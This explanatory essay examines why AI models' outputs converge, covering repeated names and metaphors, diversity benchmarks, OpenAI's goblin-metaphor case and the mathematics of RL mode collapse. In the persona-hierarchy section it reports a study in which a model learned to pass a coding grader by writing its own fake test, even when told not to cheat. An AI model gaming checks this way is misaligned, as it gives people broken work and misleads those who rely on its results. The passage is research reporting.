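The request doesn't call for a lighthouse, so these details are defaults, like the indigo button. All four models use the lighthouse, but the names nearly identify which model wrote the text. The Reddit column exaggerates the gap because people on that forum respond to detailed prompts, and a writer given a prompt about dragons has little reason to include a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno used small, cheap models, though they report that larger ones from the same families behave similarly.

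Models also repeat names in response to other requests. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected stories in four languages from 20 models and calculated the chance that two characters picked at random share a name. If each name appears c times among N characters, the chance is Σc(c − 1) ÷ N(N − 1). For example, if four of ten characters are called Elias and the other six all have different names, the chance is 12 ÷ 90, or about 13%. Without any countermeasures, the models averaged 7.3%, the same as if every character's name were drawn from a list of about 14 equally common names. When the usual names were banned, the models mostly repeated new ones, much as Claude moved to another fixed palette when cream was banned.

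The evidence on stock phrasing is less clear. *Antislop* (2025) found "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often in some models' output as in human writing. *SlopBench* (2026) compares models with human writing in four domains, and in three of them its median model uses "not X but Y" no more than people do. Six of its sixteen types of stock phrase, including three of the best known, are no more common than in human writing wherever the benchmark scores them. The gap is largest for em dashes, though the age of the human texts may explain some of it. A familiar complaint about phrasing can therefore be out of date, or true of only some models. *Not X, but When* (2026) found that the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y" becomes more frequent over the course of training, but its evidence is observational and cannot show which stage or data is responsible.

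### Plots

A name is a small part of a story and easy to change. Plots are harder to compare, so Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked judges which of two stories had a plot closer to that of a third. They used stories that people had posted in response to 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, and stories that ten models wrote from the same prompts.

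Human judges chose which of two stories, one by a person and one by a model, was closer to a third. When the third story came from a different model, they picked the model's story 91.1% of the time. When it came from another person, they still picked the model's story 72.7% of the time, though in only 11 comparisons. If that result holds up, a person's story tends to be closer to a model's than to another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the leading models converge on a generic "mean" narrative, which is fairly close to many human stories but lacks their spread. An automated method that agreed with the human judges 82% of the time extended the test to every model. It matched model-written stories with human ones in only 9.2% to 16.8% of comparisons.

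This is a better human baseline than the one in the interface benchmark. It compares stories by different people with stories by different companies' models on the same prompt. The human stories in each pair were posted within 15 minutes of each other, so the second writer had little time to react to the first. However, all the human stories had at least 100 upvotes, and readers may favor unusual plots.

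The repetition extends to incidental details. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), 16 of 100 continuations of one story used a bakery as a landmark. A reader of only one continuation would have no reason to find the bakery generic.

Similarity across different prompts bears more directly on the claim about training. *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026) tests for it with a method that resembles Shadeed's blurred page. The researchers compared stories that models had written on the same topics for different nationalities, then masked the words that marked a culture. The masked stories resembled one another more than the originals did, and more than stories with the same number of random words masked. The stories therefore shared a template beneath their cultural details, although some signs of nationality survived the masking. Because the topics were the same, the result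 shows a pattern across related requests and is weaker evidence about unrelated ones.

### Rivers of time

When someone asks a model for a metaphor about time, the answer is usually a river. Schaeffer and colleagues put the request to 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. A sculptor came second, at 18.4%. (Some answers offered several metaphors.)

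The example comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, which gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some of the overlap was word for word. Asked for a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

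Schaeffer and colleagues compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what answers with different ideas would give. The higher scores are harder to explain this way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of the pairs from a single model exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety, compared with 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs.

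Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus, and time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. They collected human answers in a small pilot but did not use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people by giving 102 online volunteers and 22 models three standard creativity tests. The tests asked for unusual uses for an object such as a fork, a chain of associated words, and ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The answers are short, which limits how much a shared style could make the models' ideas look more alike than they are. For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept only one model from each of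 seven developers. The models' answers were individually at least as original as people's, but much more similar to one another. Prompting the models to be creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than people's.

*IDEAFix* (2026) reports a comparable pattern in product ideas. Changing the brief made individual ideas more novel, but models from different providers kept proposing digital and technological solutions.

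### Are rival models growing more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 the unusual-uses test and the ordinary requests from *Artificial Hivemind*. They compared models of about the same age from different providers. The average embedding distance between these models' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the unusual-uses test, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the ordinary requests. The downward trend appeared in all 1,000 re-runs with different models representing each family.

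A second study agrees on that measure but not on most others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026. Embedding distance between the models fell by 10.0%, but it grew by 9.6% when the researchers matched the answers sentence by sentence, and differences in how the answers ended grew by 169%. Of the 21 measures that changed significantly between models, 14 moved towards greater difference, while within a single model 17 of 22 moved towards greater repetition.

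The sentence-level result deserves more weight because its measure is closer to what readers notice. On 90 pairs of answers, that measure had a correlation of 0.606 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.417 for the embedding of the whole answer. Embeddings barely tracked similarity of form. So newer models repeat themselves more, and competing models increasingly write about the same things, but often with different details and wording. The models studied were smaller ones whose sizes varied between years, so the trends may differ for the largest commercial systems.

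Qiu and colleagues also compared 18 models on a common scale:

N = (random distance − distance between models) ÷ (random distance − distance within a model)

A score of 1 means that another model's answer is as close as a second answer from the same model. A score of 0 means that it is as far away as a randomly chosen answer, usually to a different prompt. Whole-answer embeddings score (0.895 − 0.176) ÷ (0.895 − 0.101), or about 0.91, while opening phrases score 0.115. Different models' answers are therefore similar in content but begin differently. The 0.91 is so high partly because random answers usually concern other topics and are therefore far away. Another model's answer is still 74% further away than a second answer from the same model (0.176 versus 0.101).

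### Counting only the good answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct answers instead of using similarity scores, which are hard to picture. Asked five times to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, GPT-4o gave Silver Mist, Silvermist twice, Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. The eight researchers suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. They were all from one institution, which if anything should have narrowed their range.

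The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. A trained classifier treats two answers as distinct if someone who had read one would probably gain from reading the other, so two stories that differ only in their characters' names do not count as distinct. The classifier matched human labels 79% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers out of ten, GPT-4o averaged 2.88, and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B averaged 6.74. All these models are old now, and Llama's lead may be partly due to bad answers, as with the incomplete pages in the interface benchmark.

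Zhang and colleagues therefore added a score for usefulness. Each new answer gets a quality rating from 1 to 10, and a repeat gets zero. Later answers count for less, on the assumption that a user asks for another only 80% of the time. Ten copies of an answer rated 8 score about 1.8, while ten different answers rated 4 score 4. On this scale Llama-3.2-1B drops to 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27.

The same reasoning produces the main challenge to the idea that post-training makes models less varied. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li et al., 2025) compared base models with versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference training or RL. It used 100 story prompts and 108 programming tasks that specify a program's input but not its purpose. A program counts as valid if it runs on the test inputs without errors and returns something. Two programs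 count as the same if they return the same results, even if their code differs. The simplest version of the score is the number of distinct valid programs divided by the number of attempts.

Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models often looked less varied on measures that ignore quality, yet produced a greater variety of acceptable outputs than base or supervised models did, for both code and stories. Among working programs alone, the preference-tuned models were less varied, but they came out ahead because many more of their programs worked. Suppose a base model writes 20 programs, of which four run, and all four do different things. It scores 4 ÷ 20, or 0.20. If a preference-tuned model writes 20 programs, of which 18 run but do only nine different things, it scores 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45, even though half of its working programs are redundant.

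This helps someone who generates many drafts and discards the failures, since preference training leaves more distinct drafts worth keeping. Some of the variety lost in training was also not worth keeping. But this does little to answer the complaint that polished answers resemble one another. The advantage depends on removing failures, and current models produce fewer of them. In the interface benchmark's main comparison, most of the differences were already among good pages. The test also covers only repeated answers to one prompt, so it doesn't measure habits that carry over to other requests.

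### What likeness between rivals can show

Similar training environments would make rival companies' models alike, but so would shared web text, graders who share a preference for familiar answers, or training on one another's outputs. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests contamination from AI-generated training data as a possible cause, and Patel and colleagues say they cannot rule out that some developers trained their models to imitate others. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) adds that most models share a basic design and training objective. Because these explanations predict similarity between rival models about equally well, the similarity is compatible with the claim about environments but gives no reason to prefer it.

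Particular defaults are better evidence of where sameness comes from than the overall level of similarity. The comparison of time to a river could easily come from the web, where people have long used it. The lighthouse is harder to explain that way. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo's public training data and found that "lighthouse" appears about five times per million words in the online fiction. In OLMo's own stories, the figure is 1,959. The name "Elara" rises from 1.2 per million words in online fiction to 108 in the fiction used for post-training, and then to 6,626 in the model's output. The last jump is partly an effect of the test, because many stories in the training data answer requests for fan fiction with ready-made characters, while "Write a story" leaves the name open. Even so, the name's frequency on the web cannot explain how often the model uses it.

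Post-training is the obvious possible cause, but few of its examples contain the words in question. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo's post-training data, only 3,053 contain any of the eleven words. Their share rises from 3.0% of the stories in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in RL. Hamilton and Mimno think that other companies probably used the same preference data, which would explain why the lighthouse also appears in their models' stories, but those companies keep their data private. They also speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving inoffensive lighthouse keepers as the safest choice. If so, the sameness results from what graders penalise, and adding new kinds of task might not remove it. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that convergence is already latent in base models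 and that tuning reveals or amplifies it.

Differences between companies' models, such as Gemini's Elias and GPT-5.4-Mini's Mara, suggest that some repeated patterns come from each company's own process. The grouping by company in the interface benchmark suggests the same, and *Antislop* found that overused patterns cluster within model families and differ between them. Identifying which part of the process is responsible requires either an experiment that changes only one part or access to the company's training records. OpenAI used such records to trace its models' goblin metaphors.

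## A traced case: OpenAI's goblin metaphors

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, traces the habit to a reward intended for one optional personality in ChatGPT. It draws on the scores that graders gave during training, which outside researchers cannot see. This is unusually direct evidence for the last part of the claim about environments, that habits learned on a few tasks appear in answers to unrelated requests.

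### From a complaint to a reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. It doesn't give a starting rate, so "goblin" may still have been rare even at 2.75 times its earlier frequency.

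GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later, and this time the analysis found that goblin mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, called "Nerdy". Choosing a personality added a standing instruction, called a system prompt, to the user's conversations. Nerdy's told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had picked up an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

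The instruction to be playful explains some of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore looked at reinforcement learning, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare attempts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with attempts at the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the attempts with creature words higher. Comparing attempts at the same task rules out the explanation that goblins turned up in easier tasks.

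OpenAI doesn't report how large the preference was, but a small one may have been enough. Suppose a model makes four equally good attempts at a task, and the grader gives 0.81 to the one with a goblin and 0.80 to each of the others. Group relative policy optimization, which rescales each score relative to the others in its batch, would turn these into about +1.73 for the goblin and −0.58 for each of the rest. A gap ten times as wide would produce the same adjusted scores. OpenAI has not said which method it used, and real attempts differ in many other ways that affect their scores. Still, *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect in experiments with judges that had different preferences. The difference between judges made up only a few per cent of the variation in the scores, yet removing it stopped the preference from passing to the trained model. Replacing the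 scores with rankings had no detectable effect.

Goblins also appeared in ordinary conversations, where the Nerdy reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The words could still be heavily concentrated in Nerdy responses, because the two rates could start at very different levels. For example, if goblins went from 2% to 8% of Nerdy answers and from 0.02% to 0.08% of the others, both rates would have quadrupled, but a user without the personality would still rarely see one.

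OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise supports this but doesn't prove it, because both rates come from the same training and something else in it could have raised them together. OpenAI has not published a comparison run without the Nerdy reward.

### How the habit reached GPT-5.5

Companies often reuse a model's own answers as training examples. OpenAI describes how this could turn a small preference into a lasting habit:

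1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers contain a distinctive tic, such as a goblin.
3. The model produces the tic more often in its later attempts.
4. Developers use some of those attempts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples and produces the tic more readily still.

The fourth step matters most for the spread of goblin metaphors. A reward can be limited to conversations with the Nerdy prompt, but once an answer with a goblin metaphor enters a general set of training examples, the model may learn it as a normal way to answer any user.

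GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and a search of its fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Withdrawing a personality removes an instruction from conversations, but it doesn't undo what a model has already learned from examples. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, goblin mentions did fall when OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, as one would expect if the Nerdy prompt was still causing most of them.

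Such a loop does not always keep strengthening a habit. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that repeated feedback can systematically amplify a model's initial flaws. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* by giving models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and training each new generation on the previous one's answers. With supervised fine-tuning that restarted from the original model each time, the trait usually held steady or faded. With enough examples, it could last for at least 20 rounds without growing. In a version that used free-form documents, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

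Preference training, by contrast, reliably made traits grow when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its latest answers over the original model's. Restarting from the original model in each round mostly prevented this. The experiments used small datasets and two families of open models, so they may not predict what happens at OpenAI's scale. They do suggest that imitation alone would have done more to preserve the goblin metaphors than to multiply them. Their continued increase is easier to explain if a reward or preference training also reinforced them.

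The experiments also show that a recurring habit is different from a loss of variety. As a trait grew under continued preference training, the model's word choice at first became less predictable, so it was finding more ways to express the same trait. OpenAI counted words rather than comparing whole answers, so its figures show a new default across many prompts but not whether the answers became more alike apart from the goblins. A loss of variety can also spread, for example from one maths question to another.

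### Fixing it, and noticing it

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered out training data that contained the creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, is to "never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. It suppresses the words without changing the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

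The ban appeared twice in a prompt that OpenAI released with Codex's code, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, and users began guessing at the reason days before the company explained it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a service that compares models, which had seen creature words increase in its own traffic without any such ban in place.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* had less success finding goblins. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, and it mentioned no goblins in ten answers about fantasy and adventure. Based on these and other short tests, the post tentatively attributed the goblins to a state that coding personas sometimes bring out, rather than to training on human feedback. This was partly right, since the personality prompt did matter, but the training records pointed to a reward. Short tests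 can easily miss a habit of using goblins as metaphors, because the habit doesn't have to affect which animal a model names in a quiz.

Even the successful investigation depended on luck. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary published the following week, points out that people noticed the problem because it involved a single noun, which anyone can search for. A preference for one page layout or one way of framing an argument would be much harder to find. If OpenAI's graders had preferred cream backgrounds, for example, counting words would not have revealed it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models, which are trained to score answers, can favour the familiar phrasing of particular model families, and that developers may miss some biases unless they measure carefully.

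### When a habit stays where it was taught

The goblins inspired a controlled experiment by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They had a model answer ordinary user requests as a playful mentor who always mentions a goblin. When asked for the time in Perth, for example, it passed on "the ancient wisdom of the goblins". They then fine-tuned small open models on these answers under different system prompts and counted mentions of goblins under the training prompt and under other prompts.

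How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. A model that learned it under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. When a model learned the habit only under a persona prompt, the habit hardly spread to other prompts. The averages for three persona prompts show that the order of training could change this.

| Training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
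|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

In the last row, training under the persona raised the rate elsewhere from 46.4% to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt, so the effects of training spread widely if it changes this default but stay local if it targets a distant persona. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four behaviours, a habit generally stayed more confined when the model's internal activity under the training prompt was further from its normal state. The average correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

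This fits the later part of OpenAI's account well, because more training under the Nerdy prompt could have spread the habit further once goblin answers had entered the general fine-tuning data. But it makes the earliest spread harder to explain. One of the persona prompts was the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and a habit learned under that line alone stayed largely confined to it. Goblins may already have been part of GPT-5.1's ordinary answers, which would fit OpenAI's remark that the pattern may have started before that model.

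Another possibility is that reinforcement learning spreads habits more easily than imitation, the only method used in the goblin experiment. Zhao and colleagues separately used reinforcement learning on coding problems, with a grader that the model could pass by writing its own fake test. The model learned this trick under a prompt that described it as an expert programmer. It used the trick in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. But an expert programmer is arguably closer to a model's normal role than a playful mentor is, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

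### Whether more environments would have helped

OpenAI's findings are good evidence that a habit rewarded in one narrow condition can spread to others, and the contaminated fine-tuning data could plausibly have entrenched it. They are much weaker evidence that too few environments caused the problem. Nerdy was one condition within a broad training programme, and the preference for creatures appeared in most of the datasets OpenAI audited. Those datasets could have covered very different subjects and still shared a grader that scored mentions of goblins higher. More tasks scored by the same reward would have given the model more opportunities to learn the habit.

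A model can also learn a general habit from a small share of its training, even when the rest is broad. *OpenAI新论文* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes another OpenAI study in which 5% of the reinforcement learning data rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The other 95% was the company's standard mix. The resulting model did better across a broad range of behaviour tests than one trained on the standard mix alone with the same amount of computing. The trait data covered twelve fields, from medicine to law, so it was more varied than a single personality. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main result on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, including in subject areas left out of the trait training, but got much weaker results on other models.

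Some kinds of added variety might have kept the goblins from spreading to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues repeated their training under "You are a helpful assistant", but mixed in answers that the original model had given without a system prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.0%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 62.7%. A penalty for changing the model's ordinary answers worked almost as well, without added examples. Both methods preserved the model's normal behaviour outside the training prompt. A new environment would do that only if its examples or its grader discouraged goblin mentions.

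## Why reward training can concentrate outputs

OpenAI's goblins began with a grader that scored some answers slightly higher than others. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's outputs when the grader scores two good answers equally, because the model already produces one of them more often.

### How the commoner answer gains

Suppose a model is asked for the coffee roaster's landing page. Half the time it makes a page with a centred headline, 30% of the time a split page with text on the left and a photograph on the right, and 20% of the time a broken page. The grader gives either working page a reward of 1 and the broken page 0, so the average reward, J, is 0.8.

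In the simplest mathematical version of RL, each option i has an adjustable score, or logit, zᵢ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zₖ)

Raising an option's logit slightly raises its own probability at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers the probability of each other option k at the rate pᵢpₖ. Multiplying each change by that option's reward and adding up the results gives the effect on the average reward. Training moves the logit in proportion to that effect:

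Expected update to zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The update is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for the centred page, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the split page and 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 for the broken one. Both working pages score 0.2 above the average, but the centred page gets a larger update because the model makes it more often.

The same thing happens in a batch of ten attempts with five centred pages, three split pages and two broken ones. Group relative policy optimization gives each working page, centred or split, an adjusted score of +0.5 and each broken page −2. The centred pages contribute +2.5 in total and the split pages +1.5, although the grader scored every working page equally.

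Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this rule and conclude that maximising the average reward makes collapse inevitable, even with perfect exploration. They describe a rich-get-richer loop in which a larger share of the attempts brings a larger update, which brings a larger share again. Applying the rule to the roaster's pages in very small steps gives this path:

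| Broken page | Centred page | Split page | Centred pages per split page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 66% | 29% | 2.3 |
| 1% | 78% | 21% | 3.8 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 10% | 9.5 |

The concentration slows as the model improves. If every attempt earns the same reward, rᵢ − J is zero and so is the expected update, so the centred page becomes more likely only while some attempts still fail. Reducing broken pages from 1% to 0.1% takes about eight times as much training as reducing them from 20% to 1%. Group relative policy optimization lessens this slowdown because it divides the reward difference by the batch's standard deviation, which also shrinks as failures become rare.

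The collapse depends on the training algorithm, although Sinha and colleagues present it as independent. A method that moved each logit by rᵢ − J, without the factor pᵢ, would raise the logits of both working pages equally and keep the ratio of their probabilities at five to three. The proof also assumes that each finished page has its own logit. A real model generates a page token by token, so making one page more likely also changes the probabilities of other pages that share its code.

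Their experiments suggest that the effect still matters outside the simplified case. In one, a model moves across a grid to either of two endpoints with equal rewards. Thirty-five routes lead to one endpoint and seven to the other. The model reached both early in training, but by the end nearly all its attempts finished at the endpoint with more routes, despite a bonus for randomness. Web pages could have a similar imbalance. If a model can write a centred page in many slightly different ways but an unusual layout in only a few, the centred page starts with an advantage unrelated to its quality.

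Sinha and colleagues also trained a small language model, Gemma-3 4B, on puzzles with a known list of valid answers, such as every causal diagram that fits a set of observations. After group relative policy optimization, the model's repeated samples included 16.0% of the valid diagrams, 31.6% of the valid block structures in a second puzzle and 9.5% of the valid logical expressions in a third. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurred raised all three figures, which supports their diagnosis. But the comparison doesn't include the model before RL, so it can't show how much variety the training removed.

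### What the drift penalty changes

Most practical methods also penalise a model for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before RL. The penalty is a coefficient, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Training then maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the trained model's probability of giving answer y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot help. The quantity r(y) − β ln(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) must therefore be the same for every answer, which gives

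π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", since the probabilities still have to add up to one. For any two answers a and b,

π(a) ÷ π(b) = [π_ref(a) ÷ π_ref(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) ÷ β)

The trained model's odds of producing one output over another are the reference model's odds multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. The table shows the effect when a grader scores one of two layouts 0.1 higher than the other.

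| β | Odds multiplied by | Favoured layout's share, if the two began equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | practically 100% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to argue that variety is lost because the intended target is itself concentrated, so a better optimiser would only get the model there more reliably. They give 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty that leaves effectively one solution. At that setting, even the reward gap of 0.01 in the earlier goblin example would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness doesn't solve the problem, because differences in reward still have exponential effects.

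When two answers earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is one and the trained model keeps the reference model's odds. At β = 0.05, the roaster's broken page almost disappears, and the centred and split pages settle at 62.5% and 37.5%, the reference model's five-to-three ratio. Without the penalty, the ratio between the two had passed nine to one by the time the broken pages fell to 0.1%. The penalty therefore removes the rich-get-richer effect from the final target, though a run that stops early may still be more concentrated than that target. Sinha and colleagues similarly describe the penalty as opposing the pressure toward concentration and needing careful tuning.

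But the penalty also preserves the reference model's imbalance between answers that score equally. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* points out that weakening the penalty does not help a rare answer that scores no better than a common one. If the reference model makes 100 centred pages for every split page, and both earn the same reward, the trained model has the same ratio at its optimum. With a penalty weight of β = 0.05, the split page would need an extra reward of 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23, to become equally common. A pass-or-fail grader gives it no extra reward because both pages pass.

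*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove that the best model under the penalty gives some probability to every answer the reference model could give, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This is correct if collapse means that an answer becomes impossible, but an answer can remain possible and still be too rare for most users to see. In the table's third row, the less favoured layout has a probability of 0.67%, so someone who asked for ten pages would have only about a 6.5% chance of seeing it at least once.

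The form of the penalty also matters, as the database experiment in *The Choice of Divergence* showed, but changing it does not reliably prevent concentrated outputs. KL divergence is asymmetric. The reverse version, used in the formula above, averages over the trained model's answers, while the forward version averages over the reference model's. A common rule of thumb is that the reverse version pushes a model towards one kind of answer and the forward version keeps it covering many. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this rule does not hold reliably in RL, where either version can lead to a concentrated target distribution. The strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards matter more.

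### Graders' taste for typical answers

A grader could easily favour one layout by 0.1 without anyone intending it. *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper, attributes much of the loss of variety to typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge statements as more truthful when they are easy to process.

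The paper models the bias by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, the base model's probability serves as a measure of how typical the answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. The paper also includes a noise term. To estimate α, the researchers used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more probable answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5.

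This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but it is less clear that they favour it because it is familiar. Two correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear prose may also be more predictable, so some of the measured bias could be a reasonable preference for better writing.

Substituting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y) ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

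Any positive α makes γ greater than one, which widens the differences already present in the reference model. If α equals β, γ is 2, and two equally useful pages whose probabilities start in a ratio of 5 to 3 end in a ratio of 25 to 9. The more common page's share of the two rises from 62.5% to 73.5%. If α is four times β, its share reaches about 93%. The estimates from HelpSteer can't go directly into this formula, because the researchers measured probability per token and the size of α depends on the rating scale, so the size of the effect remains unclear.

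When a prompt has many equally good answers, such as a request for a story or a landing page, even a slight bias toward typical text can therefore decide between them. The bias may matter less for a factual question with one correct answer, because correctness can outweigh it. Direct preference optimization aims at the same optimum as RL with a KL penalty, so the argument applies to it as well.

Collecting more ratings from the same kinds of people doesn't solve this, because a larger sample only measures their shared taste more accurately. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly could preserve the bias, and that the problem persists as the preference data grows.

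### What the model brings to reward training

The formulas above all start from the reference model's probabilities, so they cannot explain why those probabilities were uneven. Fortier and colleagues argue that the main patterns come from the base model. In the models they studied, answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any reward training. They suggest that convergence "may arise naturally from the objectives underlying LM training". A base model's objective is to maximise the likelihood of existing text.

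A model trained to maximise likelihood does best when it copies the proportions in its training text, so this training does not by itself make the most common answer universal. Suppose 40% of the metaphors for time in a collection of text involve a river and 60% involve other things. A model that gives the river a probability of 40% has an average loss of 0.67, where a lower loss means a higher likelihood. A model that gives it 99% has an average loss of 2.77, because it leaves only 1% for all the other metaphors. If a base model's answers are less varied than the text, something else must be causing the difference, such as the prompt, the limits of the model or the way developers sample its answers.

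Fortier and colleagues' own results show how much the prompt matters. They gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is" and sampled 100 continuations. The metaphors varied, and included comparisons to a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the prompt, 87% of the metaphors compared time to a river. With the same addition, two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of cases.

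This result is consistent with the likelihood objective. Text that follows a cheerful offer of help may be more conventional than text in general, and a model that reproduces those proportions will write more conventionally after such an offer. Example metaphors had a similar effect. Llama chose a river 82% of the time after three common metaphors, but 27% of the time after three less familiar ones, when it also used 26 other images. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) proposes a related mechanism, in which tuning steers a model towards stylistic words that lead into predictable passages already present in the base model.

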